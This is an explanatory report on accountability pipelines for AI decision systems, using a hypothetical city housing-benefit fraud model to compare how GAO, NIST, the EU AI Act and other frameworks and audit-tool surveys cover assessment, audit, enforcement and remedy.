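# Accountability pipelines for AI systems: from design through audit to remedy

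## What accountability for an AI system requires

An accountability pipeline for an AI system is the series of steps by which the organisations behind the system examine it, answer for it and repair the harm it does. Banks, employers and public agencies use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a welfare payment, and a person who is turned down often cannot tell that software played a part. Each system has a developer, which builds it, and a deployer, which uses it on people, though one company may be both.

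*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the many existing accountability instruments into impact assessment, documentation, audit and redress. Using these instruments does not by itself make an organisation accountable. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of these audits led to the results an audit is meant to produce, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Whether an audit has any result depends heavily on what comes before and after it.

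### An actor and a forum

In politics, people mostly use "accountability" as a term of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that researchers could check cases against. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For an AI system, the actor is usually the developer or the deployer. The forum may be a regulator, a court, a parliament, a company's board or, more loosely, the public.

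The accountability relationship has three parts: information, judgement and consequences. The third has caused the most argument. Some scholars would settle for reporting and debate, but Bovens argued that without possible consequences, an actor is merely handing over information as it pleases. He asked only that consequences be possible, and he counted informal ones, such as having to explain oneself on television. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, states more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanction. The difference matters when judging a regulator that has never fined anyone. On Bovens's definition, it can still be a forum if it really could impose a fine.

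The body that finds a fault need not be the one that punishes it. Bovens gives the examples of ombudsmen and public audit offices, which usually cannot enforce their recommendations. But parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. This works only if the findings reach someone with power who acts on them.

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) applies this scheme to software. Wieringa collected 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018 and organized them by Bovens's elements: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content of the account, and the consequences. She defines algorithmic accountability as involving a networked account, spread over several actors and the whole life of the system. This is the main complication software adds. A deployer may not know how a model works and a developer may not know how its customer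 uses it, so each can truthfully refer a forum to the other. The model itself cannot give the missing account. Kun writes of holding AI accountable, but in the mechanism he describes, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI.

A scheme with only two parties, an actor and a forum, can also leave out the person whom the system harms. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, with courts often deciding disputes over harm. This addition is sound, because a regulator can close a case to its own satisfaction while the people who lost money get nothing.

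Accountability requires more than transparency. A city that posts its model's source code online is being transparent, but no one in particular has to read the code, and the city doesn't have to answer to anyone about it. For this reason, Bovens treats openness only as a precondition of accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the same view of explainability, the capacity to give reasons for a model's outputs, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient. The same is broadly true of record-keeping, which *Accountability Capture* (2025) assesses by whether the records help an actor give its account to a forum.

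Responsibility, unlike accountability, concerns who caused a harm or had a duty to prevent it. A person can be responsible for a harm that nobody ever asks about. Someone can also be accountable without being responsible, as when a minister answers to parliament for the mistake of a clerk she has never met.

### Six stages and one city's fraud model

A complete pipeline has six stages: assessment before release, harm discovery, audit, publication, enforcement and remedy. Published frameworks divide the work differently, but a hypothetical case shows why each of these six is included.

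Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 claimants. It buys a model that scores each claim for signs of fraud, and in the first year the model flags 2,000 claims. The city stops payment on every flagged claim until an investigator checks it.

Before any of this, the developer should have tested the model and the city should have written an impact assessment, which is a documented forecast, made before use, of whom a system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. The benefits office foresees that people on hourly wages may look like people hiding earnings because their income varies from month to month. It commits to logging every flag and lifting any suspension after two weeks. This pre-release assessment ends in a decision to launch the system, change it or drop it. Later stages need the logs, the written commitments and the name of the official responsible for them.

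Harm discovery means finding out that a system is in use and that it may be hurting people. Outsiders such as claimants, advice centres and reporters do much of this work, though a caseworker may also notice a pattern. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed et al., 2024) treats it as choosing which systems and harms to investigate. Choosing the system is hard when people don't know one is in use. In its letters, the city says only that a claim is "under review". Then an advice centre sees thirty clients with stopped payments in one month, nearly all of them hourly workers, and a records request reveals the model. The centre writes a complaint that identifies a system, a group of people and a suspected harm. An auditor needs all three, because one who doesn't know about the hourly workers may test only for differences between men and women and find none.

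The third stage is the audit, in which someone independent of the team that built an AI system systematically evaluates the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards. Birhane and colleagues add that the evaluation has to serve accountability, which rules out much academic testing of models in the abstract. In the example, the city's audit office takes the case and works out from the logs that 1,400 of the 2,000 flagged claims were in order. Hourly workers had filed 800 of those 1,400, although they are only a quarter of all claimants. The average suspension had lasted nine weeks instead of the two the city had promised. The office writes a report with its findings, method and recommendations.

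Because the audit office belongs to the city, this is an internal audit, meaning one done by a separate unit of the same organisation. Ojewale and colleagues accept such a unit as independent if it stands apart from the product and engineering teams. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of the unit's work depends on how much power and independence it really has, and would call a product team's check of its own system an "evaluation" rather than an audit. A third-party audit is done by an outsider, but writers differ on how to classify an outsider the company hires. Birhane and colleagues count a firm under contract to the audited company as an internal auditor, because the company often selects and pays it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes another common scheme, which divides audits into first-, second- and third-party by who the auditors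 are and what incentives they have. Under any of these labels, readers need to know who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for disclosure of financial ties and for rules that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

Publication makes the findings available to people outside the audited organisation. The auditor may publish them, or a law may require the deployer to. The next stage depends on detail. If the city posts the whole report, a regulator can compare nine weeks with two and see a broken promise, and a claimant can see that her own case resembles the 800. If the city posts only an announcement that an audit took place and improvements are under way, it has still published something, but neither the regulator nor the claimant can use it.

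Enforcement is action by a regulator or court that makes an organisation comply or pay a penalty. It produces an order, a judgment or a fine. Here a regulator fines the city and forbids it to stop anyone's payment based on a flag alone. Kun separates the sanction from the change to the system that should follow it. This distinction is useful because an organisation can pay a fine and carry on as before. The next stage needs a ruling that covers past as well as future decisions, so that somebody has a duty to search the logs for the people affected.

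The last step is remedy for those people, which means a corrected decision, compensation or an apology. A penalty goes to the state and a repaired model benefits future claimants, so neither is a remedy for the 1,400. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, which has separate stages for acknowledging a harm, addressing it, remedying it and making wider changes. In the example, the regulator's order requires the city to send each of the 1,400 a letter clearing them of suspicion. Some of them also lost money to late fees on rent or interest on a loan, and one or two may have lost a flat. Remedy is slow because, as Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* observes, each denied benefit may need individual examination even when the original decisions were made in bulk. A model can flag 2,000 claims in an afternoon,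 but a caseworker needs much longer to reopen them.

### What a missing stage does to the rest

Suppose the audit office can only make recommendations, and no regulator has authority over the city's use of the model. The forecast was right, the advice centre spotted the pattern, the auditors found the cause and the public can read the report. The head of the benefits office still leaves the model running, and the following year another 1,400 or so honest claimants lose their payments. The city council might still step in, as parliament does in Bovens's example, by refusing to pay for the model. If it doesn't, the report won't help anyone pay their rent. As Diakopoulos points out, audits produce information that forums then have to understand and apply.

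Other gaps do less visible damage. If the city had skipped the assessment, it might have kept no logs, and the auditors could not have said who was flagged or why. Without publication, each of the 1,400 would have thought their delay was an isolated case, and few would have appealed. A pipeline that stops at enforcement can look like a success in the newspapers, because a fine was paid and a model was switched off, even though the claimants are no better off.

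Some stages are harder to replace than others. A reporter can sometimes substitute for a missing complaints office, and bad publicity for a fine. But it is hard to think of a substitute for the power to reopen a decision and repay the person affected.

### Evidence that a stage works

Each stage produces documents, such as impact assessments and audit reports, that are easy to count. Counting them measures output. Measuring the effect means checking whether fewer people are harmed, the organisation behaves differently, and losses are made good. For the benefits model, output and effect diverge at every stage.

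| Stage | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | The benefits office files a forecast | The office changes the model or its own rules before launch, and fewer honest claimants lose payments |
| Harm discovery | A complaints form goes online | Complaints lead someone to the fault while it is still possible to limit the damage |
| Audit | The auditors deliver a report | The city corrects the fault they found |
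| Publication | The report appears on a website | A regulator, court, council or claimant makes use of it |
| Enforcement | The regulator issues an order and a fine | Wrongful suspensions fall, in this city and perhaps in others |
| Remedy | The city opens a compensation scheme | The 1,400 have their money |

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which weighs DNA evidence in criminal cases. An audit in that field can plausibly claim to comply with the governing standard and still fail to deliver what the standard's creators wanted. Such an audit may even do harm by making a poor system seem credible, a practice known as audit washing.

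Some proposed measures of success fall between output and effect. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts an audit as a success if developers use its information to produce a model that then passes. This is better than counting reports because it requires the model to change. But the city could retrain its model, pass the second audit and still suspend payments for nine weeks at a time, because the delay comes from a shortage of investigators, not the model. Someone would have to track what happens to claimants to notice this. Percy and Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, call for more emphasis on monitoring such outcomes.

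Effects are harder to establish than outputs, partly because they have several possible causes. If wrongful suspensions fall by half in the year after a fine, the fine may be the reason, or the city may have hired more investigators, or fewer people may have applied. A comparison with similar cities that received no fine would help. Prevention is even harder to observe. Bovens points out that accountability also works in advance, because organisations adjust their conduct when they expect a forum to judge it. A regulator that has never issued a fine may therefore have deterred every city from misconduct, or none. Its enforcement record would be the same in both cases, and only figures on how many honest claimants lost their payments could distinguish them.

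## The proposed frameworks and the stages each covers

Most published frameworks for AI accountability include detailed instructions for examining a system before launch, but few include any for the last stages. Of nine prominent frameworks, only one has a procedure for enforcement and only one, a different one, has a procedure for remedy, so anyone who adopts just one of the nine will need another source for the stages it lacks.

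Three of the frameworks come from US government bodies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a collection of questions and audit procedures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advises the federal government in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024).

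Academics wrote four more frameworks. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh identify which records an organisation should keep so that others can review its automated decisions. *capAI* (2022), by Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, is a procedure for checking a system against the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit into seven stages and sort audit tools by stage. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues design and try out an assessment for outsiders to conduct. The remaining two frameworks are the due diligence guidance of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the AI Act itself, the only one with the force of law.

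In the table, "procedure" means a framework gives steps, questions or criteria that one person could follow and another could check. "Named" means the framework calls for the stage, or relies on it, without explaining how to carry it out. The scores reflect only what is written, so a framework with many procedures may still fail in practice.

| Framework | Assessment before release | Harm discovery | Audit | Publication | Enforcement | Remedy |
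|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Procedure | Named | Procedure | Named | Absent | Absent |
| NIST | Procedure | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Named |
| capAI | Procedure | Named | Named | Procedure | Absent | Absent |
| Kim and colleagues | Procedure | Named | Procedure | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent |
| Cobbe, Lee and Singh | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
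| NTIA | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| OECD | Procedure | Procedure | Named | Procedure | Absent | Procedure |
| EU AI Act | Procedure | Procedure | Procedure, for some systems | Procedure | Procedure | Named |

### Instructions for organisations and their assessors

GAO organises its framework around governance, data, performance and monitoring, and divides these into 31 key practices. Each practice comes with questions for managers and procedures for auditors, who collect and review documents and interview staff. Under the practice on human supervision, for example, the auditor collects assessments of the workload that people and the system share. In the benefits office from the earlier example, such an assessment would probably have exposed the shortage of investigators, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

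For monitoring, GAO wants an organisation to decide in advance how much "drift" it will tolerate. Data drift is a change in the incoming data from the training data, as when more claimants take hourly jobs. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predictions. The auditor checks whether the organisation based the tolerated range on a risk assessment and whether anyone acts when drift goes beyond it.

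The monitoring GAO recommends mostly detects a system that performs worse than its owner intended, so it is not rated a "procedure" for harm discovery, although a reader could argue that it should be. The fraud model, for example, could have stopped honest people's payments while performing exactly as it did in testing. GAO also suggests surveys and focus groups of affected people, but only to find out whether they have enough information about the system. Its transparency practice covers publishing information about the system's design and limits, not an auditor's findings.

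The two "absent" scores are also open to dispute. GAO asks how an organisation dealt with unequal effects on different groups, which might count as remedy, and calls for prompt corrective action, which might count as enforcement. But in both cases the organisation is correcting its own system. None of the 31 practices deals with repaying someone who lost money, or with a body that could order repayment.

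Agreement among experts is the main evidence for the list. GAO held a forum with 23 experts, conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications, and it kept a practice if at least two independent sources called it important. Forum participants then commented on a draft. GAO did not test whether agencies that follow the practices harm fewer people, and it acknowledges that the framework does not set a level of acceptable performance. An auditor of the fraud model would learn to compare error rates between groups, but would need another source to determine how many false flags are too many.

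NIST sorts its guidance into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation maps a system's context and likely impacts, measures its risks, and then manages them, which includes deciding whether to go ahead. NIST describes results to achieve more often than steps to take, and Ojewale and colleagues find its guidance on specific evaluation techniques fairly broad, so "procedure" is a generous score for assessment. For the audit, NIST asks for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also asks for a channel through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. Remedy scores "named" because NIST does not specify who hears an appeal or what happens if it succeeds. The framework omits enforcement by design. A US–EU document that NTIA quotes describes it as voluntary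 and "not a compliance mechanism".

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would affect the passages on who should sit on a risk team, but not the provisions behind the scores in the table.

capAI takes a company through an internal review protocol that follows a system from design to retirement. Two shorter documents come out of the review: a datasheet for the EU's public database and a scorecard for customers and other outsiders. The scorecard is the reason for the "procedure" under publication, although the company fills it in itself. The audit score depends on who completes the protocol, since it amounts to an internal audit only if the product team leaves it to a separate unit.

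### The 2026 assurance framework and its tests

Kim and colleagues started from five requirements that they think existing tools rarely meet:

1. An assessment should examine both the process of building a system and the outcomes of that process.
2. It should be end-to-end, covering every stage of the system's life and everyone with a part in it, from executives to the people affected.
3. It should give the assessor clear instructions.
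4. It should produce concrete recommendations for improvement.
5. It should come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

In their prototype, the assessor first finds people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. A responsibility matrix shows whom to question about each stage, and an interview protocol supplies the questions. The assessor also collects data, code and documentation, then grades each aspect of the system from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for process and once for outcome. For instance, a team is lagging on organisational feasibility if it never considered how staff currently do the task. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings. One of these is for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge, which is useful because it stops a company from getting a clean report by refusing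 to cooperate.

Two members of the research team tried the prototype on real systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down, and seven people at a public agency about a system for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. The researchers used the interviews at the firm to design the grading rubric and then revised the interview questions before starting at the agency, so they tested a more or less finished instrument only at the agency.

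The interviews revealed several problems. Executives at the firm wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, so they had pushed for the tagging tool with little evidence that it was feasible. At the agency, one end-user wanted to know the model's later effects but had no way to find out. Both organizations had lost knowledge through staff turnover, and three successive teams had worked on the housing system. The researchers conclude that assessment is most useful when it begins early, while problems are easy to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

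The team also interviewed six practitioners who had seen a ten-minute presentation of the framework but had not used it. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable, though one called it too high-level and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI.

Overall, this is modest evidence on the fifth requirement and very little on half of the first. The researchers did not collect the training data, performance figures or documentation in either pilot, so they could judge outcomes only from what people told them. They also did not interview anyone in need of housing, and one end-user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time to see whether their systems improve.

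Kim and colleagues' framework scores "procedure" for audit because an outsider grades the system against stated criteria, which is an audit in the usual sense whether or not it is punitive. Kim and colleagues would object to the word because they consider audits more punitive than assurance and borrow a distinction from accounting, in which an audit checks records after the fact and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. The framework scores only "named" for publication because it provides a template for the final report but leaves regular public disclosure as an idea for future research.

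### Frameworks that look beyond the assessment

Ojewale and colleagues describe seven stages, beginning with harms discovery and the choice of standards. The auditor then either gets access to the system through "transparency infrastructure" that its operator provides or collects data from outside. The last three stages are performance analysis, audit communication and advocacy. In their diagram, judgment and consequences come after the seventh stage. This fits Bovens's definition, but it also means that their classification of tools does not cover the two steps that complete accountability.

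Their row has no "procedure" in it because the model describes what auditors do and what tools they could use, without setting out steps to follow. This may seem harsh, given how detailed their description of auditing is. The "absent" under remedy is also debatable, since one group of advocacy tools helps people search for legal precedents that might support redress. However, finding a precedent does not in itself correct a decision.

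Cobbe, Lee and Singh model their framework on administrative law, under which courts review public officials' decisions and often examine how the officials reached them. Their framework therefore covers the whole process of automated decision-making, from before a model exists until after the decision. They divide this process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what an organisation should record at each stage. Explaining the model's output would not be enough, because that would leave out, for example, why a city bought the model and what a caseworker did with the output.

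The authors specify record-keeping in detail. It is not one of the six stages, but all six depend on it, so their row reads "named" throughout. A stricter reader would change enforcement and remedy to "absent", since the authors rely on existing courts and regulators. The more generous score seems fair because they design the records for review of individual decisions, and such a review can lead to a new decision for the person concerned.

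NTIA also names every stage without specifying any of them. After receiving more than 1,400 public comments, it described accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as regulation and liability. Its eight recommendations include mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems and federal registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) adds that developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers should report back on what it actually does. In the city's case, the developer might then have heard about the hourly workers before selling the model to the next city.

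The chain is less detailed towards its end. NTIA's chapter on consequences, *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), covers them only "briefly" and concentrates on how information could feed into lawsuits, regulation and markets. NTIA addresses remedy mainly through litigation. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* argues that disclosure can help people decide whether to pursue a legal or other remedy. This would help claimants who have a lawyer, but few people who have lost their housing benefit have one.

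The report lost its political basis within a year. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) recounts that President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told his advisers to identify actions taken under it that stood in the way of his own policy. NTIA had begun its work six months before the revoked order, and its recommendations were not rules that could be repealed. But several of them built on tasks that the order had given to federal agencies, including NIST's work on testing and evaluation, and so lost that support.

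Only the OECD sets out a procedure for remedy. Its 2018 general guidance on due diligence has six steps, and its work on due diligence for AI builds on that approach. A company adopts a policy, identifies the harm it may cause, prevents or reduces that harm, tracks the results and reports on them publicly. The sixth step is to provide for remediation or cooperate in it. The company should try to restore the people affected to the position they would have been in without the harm, through an apology, restitution or compensation. It should also take part in a process where they can bring complaints.

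Under the OECD's guidance, what a company should do about a harm depends on its connection to it. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should remedy it. One that is linked to the harm only through a business relationship should use its influence over the business partner, but isn't expected to provide the remedy itself. A developer whose customer misuses a model will naturally claim to be only linked. In the benefits case, the developer could say that the city, not the model, stopped the payments. The city could answer that the developer never warned it about irregular incomes. Both could use the OECD's categories to make their case, but the guidance provides no judge to settle the dispute. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines maintain contact points that hear complaints against companies. These offices can mediate and make recommendations but can't impose fines. Enforcement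 is therefore marked "absent", though a reader who gives more weight to public embarrassment might raise it to "named".

### The EU AI Act as a legal pipeline

The AI Act is a regulation that binds developers and deployers across the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from practices the EU bans to systems it does not regulate. Most of the pipeline applies to the high-risk level, which includes software for sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding on access to credit and essential public services. The city's fraud model would very probably fall in this level.

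The duties start with risk management. Article 9 requires the developer to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing both for as long as the system is in use. Before selling the system, the developer must also draw up technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Developers and deployers may delete the logs after only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. The auditors in the example needed a full year of logs to find 1,400 wrongful flags, so a city that kept only the minimum could have lost the records of about half of them.

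The developer then shows, in a conformity assessment, that the system meets the requirements. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the developer does this alone. Outside certifiers, called notified bodies, take part for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. The audit score carries a qualification because most of the Act's conformity assessments require no independent assessor and so would not count as audits.

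As a public body deploying the system, the city must itself assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, tell the regulator the result, and register its use of the system in the EU's public database with a summary of the findings. It must also tell claimants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. These rules are why "procedure" appears under publication. A sceptic could object that the database will contain forecasts by the city and declarations by the developer, but no independent findings.

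Once the system is running, the developer must monitor how it performs and the deployer must pass on what it notices. A developer that learns of a serious incident must inform the national regulator, called the market surveillance authority, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as physical harm. Counting nine weeks without housing benefit as a serious incident would still require a legal argument, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it qualifies.

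People outside the two organisations can then start the process. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the authority. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision demand that the deployer explain the system's role in it. Neither article entitles them to a corrected decision or to money. The Act leaves those remedies to other EU and national law, so it scores "named".

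Penalties come last, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties. But each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies, so in some countries the city might face no fine.

Much of this pipeline does not yet apply. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note brought up to date in October 2026, gives the dates now in force:

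| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, notified bodies, and penalties other than fines on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins for the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans added in 2026; a transparency duty for certain generative systems already on the market before August |
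| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public services |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, so they have been delayed by sixteen months. One reason the EU gave was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management.

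Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay leaves those demands unchanged. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint. Claimants can already complain to a regulator, but until December 2027 the city can launch its fraud model without breaking any of the Act's high-risk duties, so the regulator will have little to enforce.

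### How far "end-to-end" reaches

The term "end-to-end" has no fixed meaning in this field. Raji and colleagues, who used it in the title of their 2020 paper on internal auditing, meant the development of a system up to its launch. Kim and colleagues mean everything from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and GAO, NIST and capAI cover much the same stages. But Kim and colleagues have tested their framework only up to deployment. The housing system was not yet in use and the firm had never deployed its tagging tool, so nobody has tried the monitoring part on a running system.

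All these frameworks end when the software is retired, and none covers the people it has already harmed. Raji and colleagues could reply that a fault caught before launch leaves nobody to compensate. This is a good argument for starting early, but even a well-tested model makes mistakes. GAO could point to Congress, which can summon an agency's leaders and cut its budget. That works for federal agencies, but much less well for the "other entities" to which GAO also addresses its framework. capAI was written to fit the AI Act, which provides the regulator and the fines, so this defense holds wherever the Act applies.

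Kim and colleagues have the most developed reply. They deliberately left out punishment because they want assessors and companies to work together on improving systems, potentially on a voluntary basis. Their interviews give reason to doubt that companies would take part. One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, even in this gentler form. Kim and colleagues accept that the incentives are missing and suggest creating them through cheaper, earlier assessments and public reports. If those are not enough, the framework will need an enforcement stage in which some authority makes companies accept assessment.

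## Where the tools are, and why most stop at testing

Tools for AI accountability have much the same gaps as the frameworks for it. A tool here can be a Python package, a checklist, a database of incidents or a statement of principles. Researchers have classified these tools in two large surveys. One, of 390 tools, found many that help with measuring a model but few that help people get something done about the results. The other, of 226, found that most come without evidence that they work.

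### How 390 tools divide

Ojewale and colleagues started in August 2022 with 148 tools, which they knew from their own work or found in interviews, audit studies, news articles and official reports. They then searched Google and GitHub, focusing on categories with few examples, and ended a search when two pages of results in a row mentioned no audit tool. By September 2023 they had 390 tools, which they sorted by the seven stages of their audit model. The last column below roughly matches these stages to the six pipeline stages.

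| Category | Tools | Typical examples | Pipeline stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | 184 | Statements of principle, checklists, templates for documenting a model | Assessment before release; audit |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Software that measures accuracy or compares results between groups | Assessment before release; audit |
| Harms discovery | 43 | Incident databases, complaint forms, lists of systems in use | Harm discovery |
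| Data collection | 42 | Web scrapers, browser extensions through which users donate data | Audit |
| Advocacy | 13 | Legal search, meeting places for campaigners | Steps towards enforcement and remedy |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Interfaces through which a company lets outsiders query its model | Audit |
| Audit communication | 2 | Software for visualising datasets | Publication |

These figures add up to 412, so some tools presumably belong to more than one category. The paper's summary table has higher figures, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis, and adds up to 437, probably because it counts a tool once for every subcategory it falls into. The performance tools listed in the text (63 for accuracy, 33 for explainability, 27 for fairness and 2 for qualitative analysis) add up to 125, close to the table's 126.

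The survey's best-known result is that evaluation has six times as many tools as harms discovery, communication and advocacy combined. In Ojewale and colleagues' diagram of the audit process, evaluation includes standards, data collection and transparency infrastructure as well as performance analysis. By that definition, there are 354 evaluation tools and 58 in the other three categories, a ratio of 6.1, and the summary table's figures give almost the same ratio. The definition of evaluation affects the ratio more than the choice of figures does. About 75 of the standards tools are statements of principle and similar documents, which test nothing, and excluding them lowers the ratio to 4.8. Comparing only the 116 tools that help an auditor produce a test result with the 15 that help anyone communicate it or act on it raises the ratio to nearly eight to one.

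The shortage is more believable because the researchers searched hardest in the areas where they had found the fewest tools. But they searched for words like "tool" and "audit", which would turn up a fairness package more readily than a legal-aid clinic. The sample also leans towards free and open-source tools, which made up about 78 per cent of it. The project began at the Mozilla Foundation, which had planned it to focus on open-source tools. The private methods of consulting firms are therefore probably under-represented.

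Nearly all the tools came from English-language sources in Western countries. The team tried the Chinese search engine Baidu and added regional keywords but found nothing more. They concluded that tools from elsewhere probably exist but that their method couldn't find them. The search ended in 2023, before many of today's AI systems existed. A later workshop abstract on the project, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, puts the total at over 400 and reports the same narrow focus on evaluation. It adds that the evaluation tools often work in only one language and don't account for the setting in which people use a model.

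### Few tools come with evidence

Two of the researchers behind the 2026 assurance framework had earlier led a review of tools for "responsible AI", a broader field than auditing. For *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected the top 100 results for each of many search terms on Google Scholar and Scopus, which gave them 1,313 different papers. They dropped the many papers on other subjects, such as using AI to audit company accounts, and were left with 416. From these they selected 226 tools with concrete instructions for an identifiable group of people or phase of work.

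They divided the life of a system into nine phases and recorded which ones each tool addressed. They report the shares only for the 82 tools that came with some evidence of validation:

| Phase | Share of the 82 validated tools |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worth using at all | 17% |
| Turning the need into a technical problem | 33% |
| Data collection | 50% |
| Data processing | 54% |
| Statistical modelling | 60% |
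| Testing | 48% |
| Validation against performance criteria | 51% |
| Deployment | 23% |
| Monitoring | 27% |

Since the last phase is monitoring, no tool could be listed under enforcement or remedy. Kuehnert and colleagues also excluded tools meant for governments and policymakers, which would have removed most of the tools regulators use. Their review therefore can't show how scarce tools for enforcement and remedy are. It does show that, within an organisation's own work, far fewer tools address the decision to build a system or its life after launch than address the modelling in between. Part of this difference arises because the team sorted tools by the phase they address, not the phase in which people use them. For example, a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose and limits, counts under statistical modelling even though a user may read it after launch.

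The imbalance between groups of people is larger. Of the validated tools, 78 per cent are for developers and 54 per cent for designers, but only 18 per cent are for an organisation's leaders, 11 per cent for the staff who use the system and 10 per cent for the communities it affects. No validated tool helps the staff who will use a system judge whether it is worth having, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps affected communities do so. Many of the other tools for these communities apply only at the monitoring phase, when any harm may already have happened. One example is a browser extension that shows users which groups may be targeting them with political advertisements. A caseworker in the city's benefits office could have said before launch that there weren't enough investigators to check 2,000 flags, but hardly any tool would have prompted anyone to ask her.

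The 82 validated tools make up 36.3 per cent of the total. (The paper gives 151 as the number without validation, but subtraction gives 144.) The test for validation was lenient in that a hypothetical case study was enough to pass. Model cards passed with two hypothetical cases, and later research found that their emphasis on accuracy can draw attention away from other harms. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist and GAO's framework are the only validated tools that address all nine phases, and GAO never tested its framework's effects. The test was also strict in that it considered only a tool's own documentation, so a tool that outsiders later studied and found useful still counted as unvalidated. The 36 per cent is best read as the share of tools whose makers offer potential users any evidence.

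In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most of the evaluations dealt with usability (whether people can work with a tool) and gave little attention to the more important question of effectiveness (whether the tool changes how they develop AI). A team may find a fairness checklist clear and quick to complete, yet release the same model it would have released without it.

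A tool's popularity can't replace such evidence. The most popular performance tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. They cite research showing that people easily misuse these estimates, and that the estimates may not suit someone who wants to contest a decision. If the city told a claimant that her irregular income had contributed most to her fraud score, she would still not know whether the score was wrong.

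### What auditors say they lack

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) is the fullest survey of auditors themselves. It listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, received 152 responses, and included interviews with leaders in the field. Only 56 of the respondents had ever taken part in an audit. The survey's most quoted figure, that 7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools, appears to refer only to these auditors, which would make it three or four people. Another 38 per cent used none of the ready-made tools on the researchers' list.

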